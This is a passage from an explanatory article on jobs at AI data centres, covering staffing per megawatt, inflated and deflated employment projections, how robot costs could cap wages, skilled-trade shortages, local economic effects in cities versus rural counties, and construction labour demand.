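Even if all 100 gigawatts were in the United States, the country would have at least 12 security guards for every data-centre worker, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' page on guards. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 alone (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026), more than all 100 gigawatts would provide.

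The lower figure of 0.4 assumes roughly today's methods. If robots took over the routine work and each campus kept one guard to respond to incidents, one technician and one facilities engineer on duty at all hours, it would need 16 people, with five for each post and one manager. A hundred campuses of one gigawatt each would then employ 1,600. Spreading the same capacity over 1,000 sites of 100 megawatts would raise the total to 16,000, because each site would need the same minimum staff. At that level of automation, employment would depend more on the number of sites than on their total capacity.

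### Why some projections are much higher

The American Edge Project, a policy group that Meta formed, projects that US data centres will create about 697,000 permanent jobs, according to CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers*. If all of these jobs were on-site, they would require 697 gigawatts of data centres even at one worker per megawatt. That is more than half the capacity of all US power plants. The projection must include many off-site jobs or be based on far more workers per megawatt than AI campuses report.

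Critics of the industry publish much lower numbers. Food & Water Watch's *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026) estimates that as few as 23,000 people held permanent jobs at US data centres in 2024. The group extrapolated from Virginia, so its result depends on whether data centres elsewhere have similar staffing.

*Data Centers* (2026) reports an estimate by the Brazilian consultancy FGV Projetos that a 100-megawatt AI data centre would sustain about 1,860 permanent jobs, or 18.6 per megawatt. But at the ratios used here, such a site would have 40 to 100 workers. The companies Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned the estimate, which comes from a model of how money moves between industries.

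*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains how models of this kind count jobs. They add together direct jobs, indirect jobs at suppliers, and induced jobs, which are supported by the spending of all these workers. A technician's salary may help to pay a barber, for instance. The total is a gross figure, so it doesn't subtract work the barber would have had anyway. If robots replaced the technician, the barber would also lose the technician's business.

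### What the last human task pays

When machines do 99% of a job, the people who do the remaining 1% can become very valuable. An engineer who ends a shutdown at a gigawatt campus one hour sooner saves the owner about $860,000, which is more than most engineers earn in several years.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an "O-ring" theory of such bottlenecks, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It describes products that a single bad step can ruin, so each step is worth more when the others go well. In a data centre, for example, one badly fitted coolant hose can stop a rack of excellent chips. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied a related idea to AI in 2017, arguing that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve, however good machines become at everything else.

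A valuable task doesn't guarantee a high wage, though, because pay also depends on how many people can do the work. Most guards learn their job in a few weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a law requiring human guards would preserve the job without making it well paid. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four to five years, which keeps the skill scarce for much longer.

Once a machine can do every task in a job, its yearly cost limits what an employer will pay a person to do that job. Suppose a capable robot costs $500,000, lasts five years and needs $75,000 of upkeep a year, which comes to $175,000 a year in total. If it replaces one day worker, the owner can pay that person up to $175,000, benefits included, before the robot becomes cheaper. If it fills a round-the-clock post that takes five people, the owner can pay each of them up to $35,000, which is less than a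 typical American guard earns.

The cost of redesigning the site also caps wages. If a $20 million redesign lasted 20 years and removed ten jobs, it would cost $100,000 a year per job, ignoring interest. The owner will compare the wage with the cheapest alternative, which may be to leave the broken machine unrepaired. A worker can earn more than these caps only while no robot or redesign can replace them, or while the law requires a person.

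The rest of the economy matters as well. In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines end up doing every task. They can also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than new investment can employ them. In Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model, as computing power grows, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, a limit much like the robot's price.

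These theories describe economies that don't exist yet, so they can't predict a technician's salary in 2035. But they suggest that the last workers would do best before full automation, while machines still need human help and few people can provide it. If other industries automated at the same time, many more people would compete for that work.

### A shortage today

For now, many employers are struggling to find enough staff. Donnellan and colleagues report that 53% of the 607 data-centre operators in the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. They blame rapid growth, the retirement of experienced staff and too few newcomers. Competitors had hired away staff from 28% of the operators, which doesn't increase the industry's total workforce.

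The shortage is growing fastest in electrical work. The share of operators who reported a gap in electrical skills rose from 25% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. The same share were short of junior and mid-level operations staff, while 35% were short of operations managers and 34% of mechanical staff. Except for some of the junior roles, these are among the jobs that robots seem least likely to take soon.

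Pay differs widely between the jobs. The sources measure it in different ways, so the table is only a rough guide.

| Job | Yearly pay in the US | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Security guard, all industries | $38,370 (median, 2024) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| All occupations | $49,500 (median, 2024) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Data-centre technician | $88,000 (median) | Glassdoor, in CBS News |
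| Electrician with data-centre experience | $80,000 to $120,000 | CSIS |
| Instructor who trains electricians | $50,000 to $70,000 | CSIS |

The last two rows help to explain why the shortage persists. An experienced electrician who becomes a teacher may take a large pay cut, so training programmes can't find instructors. CSIS thinks the lack of instructors is probably the tightest limit on training. It also estimates that a training centre with realistic electrical and cooling equipment costs $5 million to $10 million.

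Companies have started paying to train workers. Besides running its own training programme, Meta has joined with trade unions on apprenticeships, Techstrong IT reports, and Google has given $10 million to train electricians. Neither the apprenticeships nor Google's funding guarantees trainees a permanent job at a data centre, and most will probably work in construction.

Someone who starts an electrical apprenticeship in late 2026 will finish in 2030 or 2031. By Cotra's median forecast, that is only a year or two before machines matter more than people in making AI's chips and power. Lee expects AI to need people for decades longer. The apprentice's career doesn't depend on which of them is right, because an electrician can also wire houses and hospitals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year across the economy. A technician who knows only how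 to swap server parts has fewer other jobs to move into.

Guards can work for many other employers, but their pay prospects are worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of guards to barely grow by 2034, but it also expects about 162,300 openings a year for guards and casino surveillance officers, mostly to replace people who leave. A guard who lost a data centre job to a robot could probably find another job, though it might not pay as well.

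The shortage of skilled trades is also little help to most people who lose office jobs. US technology companies cut nearly 140,000 jobs in 2026, by Techstrong IT's count, for reasons that included AI and ordinary cost-cutting. Data centres totalling 100 gigawatts would employ fewer people than that on site, and few programmers can work on switchgear without years of training.

### Cities gain more than rural counties

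A data centre can add more jobs to the local area than it employs itself. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) tracked US counties before and after their first data centre opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. Employment was about 0.9% higher on average in the first three years and about 3.5% higher in the longer term. In metropolitan counties, employment rose by about 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. In less populous counties, the effects on jobs and wages were negligible.

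Yue and Zeng attribute the difference to the fact that a city already has contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers who can win the data centre's business. A rural county may have to bring them in from elsewhere, and those workers take their wages home with them.

The 4.1% increase is too large to come from the data centre's own workers. In a county with 200,000 jobs, it would mean 8,200 more, while a typical data-centre building employs about 50 people. Some of the increase may come from later data centres, since counties that attracted several within five years gained more. Some may be growth that would have happened anyway, because companies tend to build where the economy already looks promising. Comparing similar counties reduces that problem but can't eliminate it.

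A study from the MIT Center for Real Estate found a smaller effect. It linked 1,584 US data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023 to about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt after three to five years, according to BGR's *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would bring about 274 jobs, mostly in transport, warehousing and professional services. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and its data end before the largest AI campuses opened. Those campuses have far fewer workers per megawatt than older, smaller sites.

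Both studies include years when people did nearly all the physical work. If robots later replaced some of the staff, counties would lose those direct jobs, but jobs at contractors and suppliers might last longer. A rural county with few suppliers would have fewer jobs left.

### Building the data centres

Construction employs far more people than operation at first, but the jobs end with each project. CSIS estimates that a megawatt of new data-centre capacity takes about five person-years of work on site. A gigawatt campus therefore takes about 5,000 person-years, or 2,500 workers for two years. Electricians do about 900 of those person-years. New power plants would take another six person-years per megawatt.

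If the finished campus employs 400 to 1,000 people, it takes five to 12.5 years to provide as much work as its construction did. Over a 20-year life, running the campus provides more work than building it, as long as robots don't replace the staff early on.

CSIS's figure may be low. YazdanPanah (2026), in *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn’t Power, It’s People*, assumes 1.1 million hours of work over 20 months for a 64-megawatt data centre, or about 8.3 person-years per megawatt. The site would have 317 workers on average but 750 at the busiest stage, when electricians, pipefitters and sheet-metal workers all have to be on site. A region with enough workers for the average could still run short at the peak.

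YazdanPanah also cites a study that puts the peak at only 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt, compared with nearly 12 in his own example. The study's range is also hard to reconcile with CSIS's estimate, because five person-years per megawatt spread over two years is an average of 2.5 workers, which is more than the study's highest peak.

CSIS models three futures for the United States. If AI spreads like electricity, with building continuing through 2030, the country will need about 140,000 more skilled workers than normal growth would supply. If AI follows the personal computer and investment levels off around 2028, it will need just over 100,000 extra workers. If AI goes through a boom and bust like that of the dot-com companies, it will need 63,000. The last scenario assumed that investment would peak in 2025, which now looks too early, as private spending on data-centre construction was running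 at $50.7 billion a year in April 2026, more than spending on general offices.

The highest of the three estimates is consistent with CSIS's figures per megawatt. Building 50 gigawatts of data centres and the same amount of power generation over five years would take 110,000 workers in an average year (50,000 megawatts × (5 + 6) ÷ 5), and more in the busiest year.

Construction jobs depend on how much data-centre capacity companies add each year, while permanent jobs depend on how much they have already built. Adding ten gigawatts a year takes about 50,000 construction workers. If companies then added only five gigawatts a year, they would need about 25,000 fewer construction workers, even though total capacity would still be growing. At 0.5 workers per megawatt, the five new gigawatts would provide 2,500 permanent jobs, a tenth of the construction jobs lost.

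Retirement would offset only some of the loss. According to CSIS, around a fifth to a quarter of construction workers are 55 or older. If a quarter of the 50,000 workers retired over ten years, 1,250 would leave each year, compared with a sudden loss of 25,000 jobs. Upgrades would provide some more work, because each new generation of chips can need different wiring and cooling.

Most of the rest would have to find work on other kinds of project. Electricians and pipefitters could do that fairly easily now, since 92% of construction firms that were hiring in a 2025 survey had trouble finding qualified workers. But a slump in data-centre building might come during a wider recession, when those firms would be cutting staff too.

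The slowdown would affect nearby towns first. The economist Greg Wright told CBS News that travelling crews fill hotels and restaurants while they build. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds lasting gains in local employment, but also that the effects on construction are stronger in the short term. A town that builds housing for 2,500 construction workers could have far too much housing two years later, when the campus opens with a few hundred staff.
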